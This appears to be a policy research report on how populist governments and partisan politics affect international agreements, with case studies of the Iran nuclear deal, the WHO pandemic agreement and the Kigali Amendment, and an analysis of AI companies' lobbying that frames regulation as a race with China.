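These findings are correlations. Populists may come to power in countries with economic troubles, which deal more with the IMF whoever leads them, and statistical controls may not fully remove that difference. Many executive directors speak for several countries, so it can be hard to tie a statement to one country's leader.

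The IMF also offers its members money and advice, so a populist who talks politely to it might cooperate less with a body that only restricts what the country may do. The study shows that hostile speeches are a poor predictor of how a government conducts private diplomacy, but a country can submit many statements without sacrificing anything for others.

Secret talks on dangerous technology could let leaders explore a deal without their own supporters accusing them of weakness. But an agreement to limit AI development or pathogen research would eventually need laws, budgets and inspections, and a government could hardly hide all of those from its voters.

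### Missing and inaccurate data

*Global Governance under Populism* (Carnegie, Clark and Zucker, 2024) finds that populist governments give international organisations less scientific information. The study takes 252 World Bank indicators on health, energy and the environment from 1990 to 2018 and calculates the share missing for each country in each year. It identifies populist leaders using a database that draws on 770 academic books, chapters and articles.

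About 54% of the data were missing under populists and 59% under other leaders, largely because many of the populists governed richer countries with better statistics. To avoid being misled by such differences, Carnegie and colleagues compared each country with itself over time. They also adjusted for worldwide changes from year to year, and for differences in income, democracy, right-wing government and IMF programmes.

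On that comparison, a populist government was associated with three or four more missing indicators out of 252. The effect was statistically significant but small, and clearest for data that governments supplied directly. In the main test, there was no significant link between populism and missing data for indicators that outside bodies estimated, or for non-scientific indicators, most of which concerned the economy.

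Populist governments also reported less accurate figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Developed countries must send these figures to the UN every year. When Carnegie and colleagues compared the reported figures with independent estimates, the gap was about 25% larger under populists. A gap of 4%, for example, would become 5%. The errors went in both directions, which suggests carelessness or weak institutions more than a systematic attempt to hide emissions.

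Populist governments might give international organisations less or worse information for two reasons. They may cut the budgets of scientific agencies or replace experts with loyal supporters, which damages the data even if they don't intend to withhold any. They may also withhold information on purpose, because they distrust foreign experts and don't want outsiders to monitor the country. One official at an energy and environment organisation compared getting data from such governments to "pulling teeth".

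Something else, such as a long decline in public administration, could have caused both the populist government and the poor reporting. Carnegie and colleagues found that more data went missing in the two years after a populist took office than in the two years before, which makes a slow decline a less likely explanation. Reporting also tended to recover within three years of a populist's departure, but the direct comparison of the years before and after departure used only 33 observations, and its result was not statistically significant. Democratic decline is harder to rule out, since it often accompanies populism and also reduces openness.

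The effect could be more serious for AI or pathogens than the average suggests, because a single unreported laboratory accident or dangerous AI test could defeat the purpose of an agreement, while a missing figure on hospital beds does limited harm. But much of the information about AI would come from companies, and nobody has tested whether populist governments interfere with what companies report.

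### Four ways to disengage

Governments can do more to weaken an organisation than withhold data. *Beyond Exit* (2024) distinguishes four forms of disengagement, which it uses to compare Hungary under Viktor Orbán, from 2010, with the first Trump administration. Trump's first term offers an example of each:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Criticism | Attacking the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the WHO |
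| Obstruction | Blocking new judges for the WTO's appeals body |
| Extortion | Threatening to leave the Universal Postal Union unless American costs fell |
| Exit | Leaving UNESCO in 2018 |

Both governments often used criticism, obstruction and extortion but rarely left. *Beyond Exit* explains this as a compromise between a populist's need to look radical to supporters and the need to get practical results in office. A populist in office can switch between these three tactics and exit as circumstances require.

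The evidence compares two well-known cases, so it shows how populists can behave but not how often they behave that way. It also lacks a comparison group of non-populist governments, which disengage too. Canada, for instance, left three organisations after passing an austerity budget in the early 2010s.

Populists can also weaken an organisation through its staff. Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026), in *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, argue that populist leaders prefer political appointees to technical experts in international organisations, partly to signal hostility to elites and partly to gain control. An AI safety body would be vulnerable to this if governments chose its inspectors or scientific advisers.

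Some populists build organisations of their own. Söderbaum and Spandler (2021), in *Together for 'the People'*, cite Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez, who helped create several in Latin America. They find that populists dislike bodies that can make decisions independently, and prefer arrangements that leave national leaders in charge. Much of this cooperation is symbolic, but populists will also work on practical problems if they think the solution benefits those they see as "the people".

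### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Trump's second term looks different from his first. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he announced that the United States would leave the WHO, and it has since done so. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes 31 as UN bodies and 35 as non-UN bodies, and says they operate against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty.

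The number of bodies on the list makes the change look larger than it is. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and that the list includes only a handful of them, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Tropical Timber Organization. Many of the other bodies on the list are forums, funds or programmes, and some, such as the UN University, have no member states. The United States is keeping its seats in the UN and the World Bank, where it has a great deal of power.

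Even so, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas name four formal organisations on the list, as many as all countries together normally leave in a year. The withdrawals have continued. The American exit from the Paris climate agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and the country is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). In September the United States left a European anti-corruption group that only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

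American climate policy shows partisan division. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, report that Trump sent no delegation to the UN climate summit in November 2026, for the second year in a row. An 18-member delegation from the House of Representatives went anyway and pressed for renewed cooperation. Other governments could reasonably expect American policy to change if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, and to change back later.

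Populism alone cannot explain the difference between Trump's two terms, since the same populist led both. Pasquettaz, in *Trump and the unmaking of multilateralism*, regards Trump's recent conduct as unusual even among right-wing populists. Giorgia Meloni attacked the EU while in opposition but spoke more about partnership after she became Italy's prime minister. Populist governments also tend to narrow their involvement rather than end it, giving less aid through international organisations while keeping or increasing the aid they control directly.

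Researchers disagree about how long the American retreat will last. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect that some withdrawals may never take effect and that a later president may reverse others. In *Five Questions on America's Withdrawal from International Organizations*, Cottiero (2026) is less hopeful. She argues that earlier withdrawals were mostly tactical, while the present ones come from consistent hostility to international organisations. The administration has also cut State Department staff and closed whole offices, so a future president who rejoined would have fewer people with the necessary expertise and contacts. She thinks the country could rejoin organisations more quickly than it could rebuild trust.

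### Exit or weaker participation

The usual damage from most populist governments is weaker participation in treaties and organisations. Withdrawals are rare, most threats to withdraw are not carried out, and about half of the countries that leave return. The damage from weaker participation may also be modest on average, if the few extra gaps in World Bank data are a fair guide. At the IMF, populist governments were more active than others, at least in private.

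That average is less reassuring for AI, because the United States, one of the countries whose cooperation matters most, is now leaving international organisations. A single government can determine whether a global agreement works, even if a hundred others behave normally. If the United States left an AI agreement, China would have less reason to stay, and the other members could not make up for its absence as they might for a lost financial contribution.

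Weak participation could be harder to deal with than withdrawal in an agreement that depends on reporting. Most organisations require six months to a year's notice before a member leaves, which gives the others time to negotiate or prepare. A member that sends incomplete reports gives no such warning. Independent inspectors could reduce this danger, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses them to monitor nuclear facilities. But populists tend to dislike bodies with independent powers, so they might refuse to join the agreements that best guard against poor reporting. If they did join, they might well stay, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that countries are no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement than those without it.

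## Case histories from nuclear, pandemic and environmental agreements

Treaty statistics cannot show why a particular agreement won or lost support, so this section examines three cases: the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, cooperation on pandemics since 2020, and the Kigali Amendment, a climate treaty on refrigerant gases. American party politics probably helped end the Iran deal. It also helped take the United States out of the World Health Organization (WHO), although the other members have their own reasons for not finishing their pandemic agreement. A polarised US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment with votes from both parties.

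### The Iran deal without Republican support

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal were the United States, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom.

About a year earlier, Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly on whether to lift sanctions in exchange for strict limits, according to LobeLog's *New Survey Indicates Majority Support for Iran Deal*. In a similar University of Maryland survey in 2015, 72% of Democrats and 61% of independents wanted Congress to approve the finished deal, but a large majority of Republicans wanted Congress to reject it.

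In March 2015, during the nuclear talks, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders. In the letter, which Cotton's office published in *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*, they warned that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen" if Congress had not approved it. Myrick connects the letter with the approaching Republican presidential primary, which gave Republicans in Congress a reason to contradict President Obama openly. Brookings' *Letters to the ayatollah, the sequel* adds that the leading Republican candidates had made similar statements, but it treats Cotton as a sincere opponent of the talks.

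Opposition at home can help a negotiator get better terms, as the Schelling conjecture predicts, but only if better terms would satisfy the opponents. Cotton had said earlier that year that he wanted Congress to end the talks. If no deal could win over Senate Republicans, Iran had no reason to offer more for their sake. It might have asked for more, to make up for the risk that the sanctions relief would not last.

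The talks continued despite the letter, and Congress failed to block the resulting deal. A law of May 2015 gave Congress 60 days to pass a resolution of disapproval, which Obama could veto. To sustain a veto, he needed the support of just over a third of one chamber, whereas a treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate. Davenport (2015), in *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*, reports that all 54 Republican senators and four Democrats supported bringing the resolution to a vote, two short of the 60 needed.

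Republicans saw an electoral opportunity. Moments after the vote, their Senate campaign committee sent press releases criticising Democratic senators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran nuclear deal survives* (2015). Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, told Iranians that a Republican president would look at the deal "anew".

### Whether the terms were to blame

The Iran nuclear deal may have lost support mainly because of its terms. Senator Chuck Schumer, one of the four Senate Democrats who opposed it, complained of weak inspections and a slow process for restoring sanctions if Iran cheated. He also worried that Iran would spend the money it received on terrorism and missiles, as Roll Call's *Schumer to Oppose Iran Deal, Citing Enforcement Concerns* (2015) reports. The Arms Control Association's *Why Schumer Is 'Technically' Wrong About the Iran Deal* replies that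 he misread some of the inspection rules and ignored restrictions that lasted well beyond ten years.

An opinion article in Israel Hayom (2019) blames Obama's concessions for breaking an earlier consensus. In 2012 both Obama and his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney, said that any agreement must end Iran's nuclear programme, but the 2015 deal only limited it. Many voters were also sceptical. In Pew Research Center's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Meets With Public Skepticism* (2015), 38% of people who had heard of the deal approved of it, 48% disapproved, and most had little or no confidence that Iran's leaders would keep to it.

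These objections can explain why some Democrats voted against their own president, but not easily why every Republican senator opposed the deal and only four Democrats did, since all of them were judging the same terms. Republicans may have been more suspicious of Iran to begin with, but the survey from a year earlier found no such gap among voters. However, that survey described a deal with strict limits, and Republicans may have thought the real one fell short of those limits.

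The order of events gives more support to the party-politics explanation. The 47 senators sent their letter four months before the text was final. On 13 July, the day before negotiators announced the deal, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, surveyed 865 voters on which arguments against it concerned them most. Schreiber's *Iran Nuclear Deal Messaging* reports that the most effective arguments linked the deal to terrorism and to the spread of nuclear weapons through the Middle East. But the negotiators had published an outline of the deal in April, so its critics had some information about its terms.

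The Lowy Institute's *Iran deal shows Congress making it harder* argues that opposition from Israel's government also energised Republicans and pressured some Democrats. Better terms might have kept the four Democratic senators and won over a few Republicans, but broad Republican support seems unlikely with a presidential primary approaching.

### Withdrawal, war and a new deal

The Brookings commentary predicted in 2015 that any president would find it hard to leave the Iran nuclear deal if it was working. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, which he could do alone because the deal was not a treaty. A ratified treaty might have lasted longer, though the United States is also due to leave the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992.

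It is less clear that hostility to the deal helped Trump win office. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), he was almost the only Republican candidate who did not promise to "rip up" the deal. He called it disastrous and said dismantling it was his top priority, but in the same speech he promised to enforce it. Republican primary voters evidently did not insist on the toughest position.

After the American withdrawal, Iran expanded its nuclear programme rather than accept a better deal, as an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft (2022) points out. When President Biden tried to revive the deal, more than 160 House Republicans promised to kill it, according to Common Dreams' *House GOP Opens a New Shameful Chapter in Diplomatic Sabotage* (2022). In May 2022 the Senate voted 62–33 against rejoining unless Iran accepted several more conditions, with about 16 Democrats in the majority.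 Another article in Responsible Statecraft (2022) attributes those Democrats' votes to a belief in Washington that opposing Iran is politically safer than supporting diplomacy, though some of them may just have disliked the terms.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran then barred international inspectors from the bombed ones. The United States and Israel struck Iran in February 2026. Myrick is reluctant to say that the United States could have prevented the war by staying in the 2015 deal, since nobody knows how Iran would have behaved.

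The war ended in June 2026 with a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The memorandum left the rest of the nuclear programme for later talks. Cotton's reaction was much milder than in 2015. He praised Trump for weakening Iran but called parts of the agreement "a step in the wrong direction", according to *Tom Cotton, Senate's foremost Iran hawk* (2026). Party loyalty may explain the change, but Iran was also weaker by then and the memorandum was only a first step.

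Electoral incentives now seemed to favour diplomacy. Katie Couric Media's *President Trump's Fragile Agreement with Iran Divides Republicans* reports that Republican strategists privately welcomed the memorandum because it lowered petrol prices before the midterm elections. Vice President JD Vance later blamed the war for the Republicans' loss in those elections.

Trump nevertheless lost interest in an agreement. On 12 November he said the country did not need one and told Vance to focus on domestic matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The next day, international inspectors reported regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels where they believe Iran stores enriched uranium, and asked for access. On 1 December Trump said Iran had not done what it was supposed to do and that he was no longer seeking an agreement, according to Xiong's *Trump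 says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026).

### Populist governments and COVID-19

Governments cooperated only to a limited extent in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and many commentators blamed populists. Pevehouse (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic, International Cooperation, and Populism*, gives three reasons why populists might resist cooperation:

- **Foreign advice.** Populists tend to distrust information from international organisations, which they associate with an elite. They may dismiss it even when it would help their country, and treat criticism from abroad as a badge of honour.
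- **Delegation.** Cooperation often means letting an international body make some decisions. Populists see this as taking power from the people and giving it to officials whom nobody elected.
- **Gains to elites.** Populists suspect that the people who negotiate an agreement will keep the benefits. Those who are also nationalists worry that foreigners will gain more than their own country does.

Pevehouse does not test these hypotheses. He cites a newspaper report that the four countries with the most infections in 2020 (the United States, Britain, Brazil and Russia) all had populist leaders. But infection counts are a poor measure of cooperation, because they also depend on testing, population and domestic health policy. Some European leaders doubted that China was keeping its promises, which is a problem of trust and verification more than of populism.

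Other research suggests that voters may not object to delegation in itself. Pevehouse describes an experiment in five European countries in which people cared more about whether they agreed with an international court's ruling than about whether it overruled a national court. A populist's supporters might therefore accept an international body whose decisions they liked.

American opinion of the WHO seems to have followed the president more than it led him. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) found that on some international issues only messages with a party label moved opinion, while on others people also listened to experts, including those from the opposing side. They also found that, before the pandemic, support for the WHO was wide and differed little between the parties. Pevehouse thinks Trump's attacks in 2020 damaged the organisation's popularity.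 If so, Trump was not responding to an existing demand to leave.

In January 2021, Biden cancelled Trump's first withdrawal from the World Health Organization before it took effect. Trump's second attempt, begun in January 2025, succeeded.

### An unfinished pandemic agreement

Despite American withdrawal, the remaining members adopted a legally binding pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO.

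Countries cannot yet join the agreement, however, because they must first finish an annex on pathogen sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators missed their original target of May 2026 and now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

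Governments still disagree about which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and what a country must do when it detects a new pathogen. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes the September talks as calm, and some delegates saw no reason to hurry. But one of the agreement's original negotiators warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

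The delay looks like an ordinary dispute over who gets what. A country that hands over a virus wants a share of the vaccine, while a country with a large drug industry may not want to promise one. Pevehouse expects populists to be suspicious on this kind of question, so populism could make the dispute worse, but countries without populist governments would also have to settle it. The absence of the United States makes any settlement less valuable, because the other members would want its drug companies' products.

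### A climate treaty with votes from both parties

The Kigali Amendment commits countries to reduce their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners. Governments agreed on it in 2016 as an addition to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. On 21 September 2022 the US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27. Algya (2022) notes in *The Kigali Amendment* that this was the first climate treaty the Senate had approved in decades.

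With 96 senators voting, the treaty needed 64 votes. The Democrats and their independent allies supplied 48, so it needed at least 16 Republicans. Twenty-one voted for it, according to the roll call in Capito (2022), in *Treaty Document No. 117-1*. Of the 33 signatories of Cotton's letter who voted, 15 supported the treaty and 18, including Cotton, opposed it. Some senators who had tried to undermine one international agreement therefore voted for another, under a Democratic president and in a Senate that was no less polarised.

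Industry support was probably the main reason. American chemical companies had developed replacements for HFCs and wanted to sell them abroad. Progressive Hub's *Senate approves international climate treaty with bipartisan support* explains that if the United States had stayed out, its companies would eventually have faced trade restrictions in member countries. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers supported ratification. Supporters also cited an industry estimate of 33,000 new manufacturing jobs.

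The treaty also required little new sacrifice at home. In 2020 Congress had passed a law, which Trump signed, to cut the production and use of HFCs by 85% by 2036. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican who had signed Cotton's letter, said she supported the treaty because, with that law in place, the government would need no new powers to carry it out. The 2020 law may be better evidence of agreement between the parties than the treaty vote, because it imposed the actual limits.

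Both sides used zero-sum arguments about China. In May 2022 a Senate committee approved the treaty without opposition, but some Republicans later objected that China would get easier terms because the Montreal Protocol counts it as a developing country. Senator Bill Hagerty said this gave "China an advantage that they don't deserve" (CNN, 2022). Supporters replied that the treaty would hurt China, whose companies still relied on older chemicals. Schumer, by then the majority leader, told the Senate that American exports would rise "while China will lose out" (Congressional Record, 2022).

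Before the final vote, the Senate unanimously adopted an amendment declaring that China is not a developing country and requiring the secretary of state to propose changing its status. The amendment may have reassured some Republicans, but its two sponsors, Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan, still voted against the treaty. Zero-sum messaging about China helped both sides, and nobody can tell from the votes which side gained more.

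The United States remains a member, but the Trump administration has weakened its domestic rules. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency gave supermarkets and other businesses more time to switch to newer refrigerants, according to the EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Delays EPA Refrigerant Limits in Affordability Push* (2026) reports that Trump presented the delay as a way to cut costs while trying to address voters' worries about prices before the midterms. The EPA says it will still meet its obligations under the 2020 law.

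*EPA's HFC Delay Tests Trump's Made in America Agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that some American manufacturers objected to the delay because it put them at a disadvantage. Industry support had been enough to get the treaty through the Senate, but it did not fully protect the rules once grocers complained about costs.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Iran deal | Pandemic agreement | Kigali Amendment |
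|---|---|---|---|
| **Main objection to the cost** | Security risks for the United States and Israel | Drug makers would have to share products | Higher costs for businesses that use older equipment |
| **American industry** | Few companies had much to gain | Drug makers could lose some control over their products | Chemical makers and major business groups in favour |
| **Verification** | Inspections, with disputes over access | Depends heavily on countries reporting outbreaks | Production and trade are fairly easy to measure, despite some smuggling |
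| **Public attention** | High | Very high during COVID-19 | Low |
| **American participation** | Joined in 2015, left in 2018 | Left the WHO and takes no part | Ratified in 2022, still a member |

Kigali had support from industry, fairly easy verification and little public attention, so the three cases cannot show which of these advantages mattered most. Concentrated economic stakes can also lead businesses to either oppose or support a treaty. Those that had to replace their equipment had a reason to resist the rules, but a few chemical companies had a strong reason to campaign for the treaty because they expected large gains.

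Researchers also tend to choose dramatic cases. Many agreements pass or fail with little notice, and including them could change the conclusions. The American decisions in these cases involved many of the same politicians, so they provide little evidence about how polarisation works in other countries. A better test would compare all the agreements that American presidents considered over several decades, including those they never sent to the Senate.

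### What AI has in common with them

As with refrigerants, a few companies would bear much of the direct cost of international AI rules. The chemical companies had a newer product to sell, but a limit on the most capable AI systems would often leave developers with less to sell. Rules on testing and security might attract more industry support, particularly from companies that already meet them and want their competitors to meet them too. Governments could strengthen that support by restricting trade with countries that don't join, as the Kigali Amendment does.

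Verifying an AI agreement would probably be more like verifying the Iran deal or the pandemic agreement than the Kigali Amendment. Weak inspections would make an AI agreement less safe and give its opponents a reasonable argument against it. Schumer's complaints about the Iran deal were persuasive partly because its inspection rules were complicated and few people could judge them.

Zero-sum arguments about China could help an AI treaty in the Senate, as they may have helped the Kigali Amendment. However, China had already accepted Kigali on terms that suited it. An AI treaty would also need China's agreement, and senators who promoted it as a defeat for China would make it harder for Chinese leaders to accept.

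AI also attracts far more public attention than refrigerants do. Republicans and Democrats now differ little on AI safety standards, but they also differed little on an Iran deal in 2014 and on the WHO before the pandemic. In both cases, a large gap opened once party leaders took opposing sides. Agreement among voters before a treaty exists therefore does little to protect it.

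## Company lobbying and the argument from a race with China

The American chemical companies that campaigned for the Kigali Amendment expected to profit from it. AI companies also lobby for policies they would profit from, and many present those policies as ways to beat China. Lobbying documents show what a company asked for and how it argued, but rarely whether its executives believed the argument.

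### What a company can gain

Race framing can help a company get at least four things:

- **Public contracts.** A company that sells AI to the armed forces can argue that the country would lose a future war without it.
- **Lighter regulation.** A company facing new safety rules can argue that its Chinese competitors will not have to follow them.
- **Subsidies and other help.** A company can ask for electricity, data centres or free use of copyrighted material in the name of national strength.
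- **Limits on rivals.** Restrictions on chip sales to China hold back Chinese developers, who compete with American ones.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, suggests in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that a company may also benefit from seeming essential to beating China, because it may become too strategically important for the government to let it fail. Its investors could then take bigger risks, since taxpayers might cover part of the losses.

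The argument also suits lobbyists because it is hard to check. A senator's staff can estimate what a testing rule would cost a company, but not how many months it would take off the country's lead over China. Few people outside the industry have the information to challenge a company's estimate. In Harstad's model of lobbying, an organised industry has an advantage over an unorganised public, and claims that only the industry can assess would probably increase that advantage.

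### From Facebook to OpenAI

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a 2026 study that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. The article traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

Technology companies soon used those fears to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about the misuse of Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Although the hearing had little to do with China, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind them.

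Companies that sell to the armed forces used the argument to ask for more spending. Alex Karp of Palantir and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI warned that China could win a military contest over AI. Scale AI won a defence department deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The warnings may have contributed to this spending, but the department might have bought the same products anyway, since AI was improving quickly and other armed forces were buying it.

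In January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". A code in the advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

The best-known use of the argument against a safety law came in California in 2024, over a bill called SB 1047 that would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. His explanation does not suggest that the warning about China decided the matter, though he may have had other reasons.

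OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used the argument most thoroughly in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the submission's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In its own submission, Google described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle.

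OpenAI would benefit from free training data even if China had no AI industry, which is a reason to treat its argument with caution. But the company was also writing for an administration that wanted to hear about China, and whose finished plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Any company that wanted something from that administration had a strong reason to mention the race.

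OpenAI had used a similar argument before it had a product to sell. *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that the company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

### Whether the argument works

Lobbyists think that invoking China works. Responsible Statecraft reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has described policymakers in Washington who favour AI regulation until he mentions China, and then say that American companies must succeed. In the same article, Hashim infers that lobbyists keep talking about China because they see results. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

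However, Andreessen has a reason to exaggerate his influence, and lobbyists can repeat an argument for years without knowing whether it changed a vote. Nobody has compared similar proposals with and without an appeal to China. The documents in the 2026 study are examples of race framing, so they cannot show how common it is among all the arguments companies make. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a broader study by AI Accountability Lab of the industry's influence on regulation, found that the dominant arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, which companies can argue even in countries that have no rivalry with China.

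The article's publisher, Transformer, also has connections to the dispute. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits Transformer, so the article is not an independent check on the study.

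It is hard to say which way these connections would bias the article. A foundation worried about catastrophic risk might welcome criticism of companies that oppose safety rules, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, in 2025. But the article discloses the funding, criticises research groups that the foundation funded, and criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for promoting race framing. Anyone can easily check the quotations from public documents, but the claims about motives depend more on the author's judgement.

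### Opposite policies against the same rival

The dispute over chip exports shows how little the goal of beating China determines policy. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of these chips and the equipment for making them.

Amodei wants tight restrictions on chip sales to China. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente", in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips they need. Authoritarian countries could then become democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a stronger military alliance. When the Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, Amodei said the sales were "mortgaging our future as a country" (Axios' *Race with China divides AI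 leaders, policymakers*, 2025).

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser, similarly argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, told Axios that the most advanced chips should stay restricted, but that there was also an opportunity to spread American technology abroad.

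The companies' positions match their commercial interests closely:

| Company | What it wanted | How this would beat China | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip sales | Chinese developers would lack computing power | Weaker foreign competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser limits on chip sales | The world would depend on American chips | Sales in China |
| OpenAI | More data centres and looser copyright limits | American models would improve faster | Cheaper inputs |
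| Palantir | More military use of AI | American forces would have better weapons | Defence contracts |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No SB 1047 | American developers would not slow down | Fewer rules for companies it invests in |

This does not show that any of them is insincere. People who believe AGI is close and will give its first owner lasting dominance have good reason to withhold chips, and may also be more likely to found a company like Anthropic. People who think AGI is distant can reasonably care more about whose hardware the world uses. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

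The disagreement is therefore about how soon AGI will arrive and whether Chinese companies can replace American chips. A politician who says only that the country must beat China answers neither question. The same slogan can also be used to justify restrictions on the companies that promote it. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to disable them for all its customers to be sure of complying. The government later lifted the restrictions.

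### How real the race is

Critics of race framing point out that China's published plans do not look like an all-out attempt to build AGI. The country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project on the American model would need.

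In 2026 testimony to a congressional committee on China, Chan, a researcher at Brookings, said China's approach to AI differs from America's. He cited reports that large American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI that year, and that Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese developers, would spend more than the $50 billion it had planned. Chan thinks Chinese developers are competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) goes further and argues that the United States is not in an AI race with China, and that such a race would not be worth running.

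However, published plans are weak evidence about secret ones, because a government would not describe a hidden military project in an economic strategy. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's limited spending may also partly reflect the export controls rather than a lack of ambition, since a country that cannot buy enough chips has to compete on efficiency.

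China has also come close to the United States in capability. Abiri cites measurements in which the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures are more than a year old, and models with similar test scores can differ more on difficult work. By 2026 Chinese models were still slightly behind the best American ones, but they were cheaper and spreading quickly abroad.

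The strongest reason to take the competition seriously is that, even without AGI, a country could gain a large military or economic advantage by putting ordinary AI into its factories, drones and intelligence services before its rivals do. China's focus on adoption would help it do that. Its government organises and subsidises data centres, computing vouchers and start-ups, as American Affairs describes, while American developers struggle to get permission for power lines. American officials would have reason to worry about this even if AI companies stopped lobbying.

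Some evidence suggests that people in China want to slow American AI development. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, describes an OpenAI report on China-linked influence operations aimed at American debates about AI, including the one over data centres. OpenAI wants more data centres, so it had an interest in publishing the report. A foreign campaign against data centres also does not mean that the local residents who oppose them are wrong.

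Several researchers accept that the United States and China are competing over AI but reject the most dramatic account of that competition. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, considers both the rivalry and the risks real, but thinks American strategy relies on an incomplete story in which the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief that the United States can lock in its lead through chips, cloud computing and better models. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

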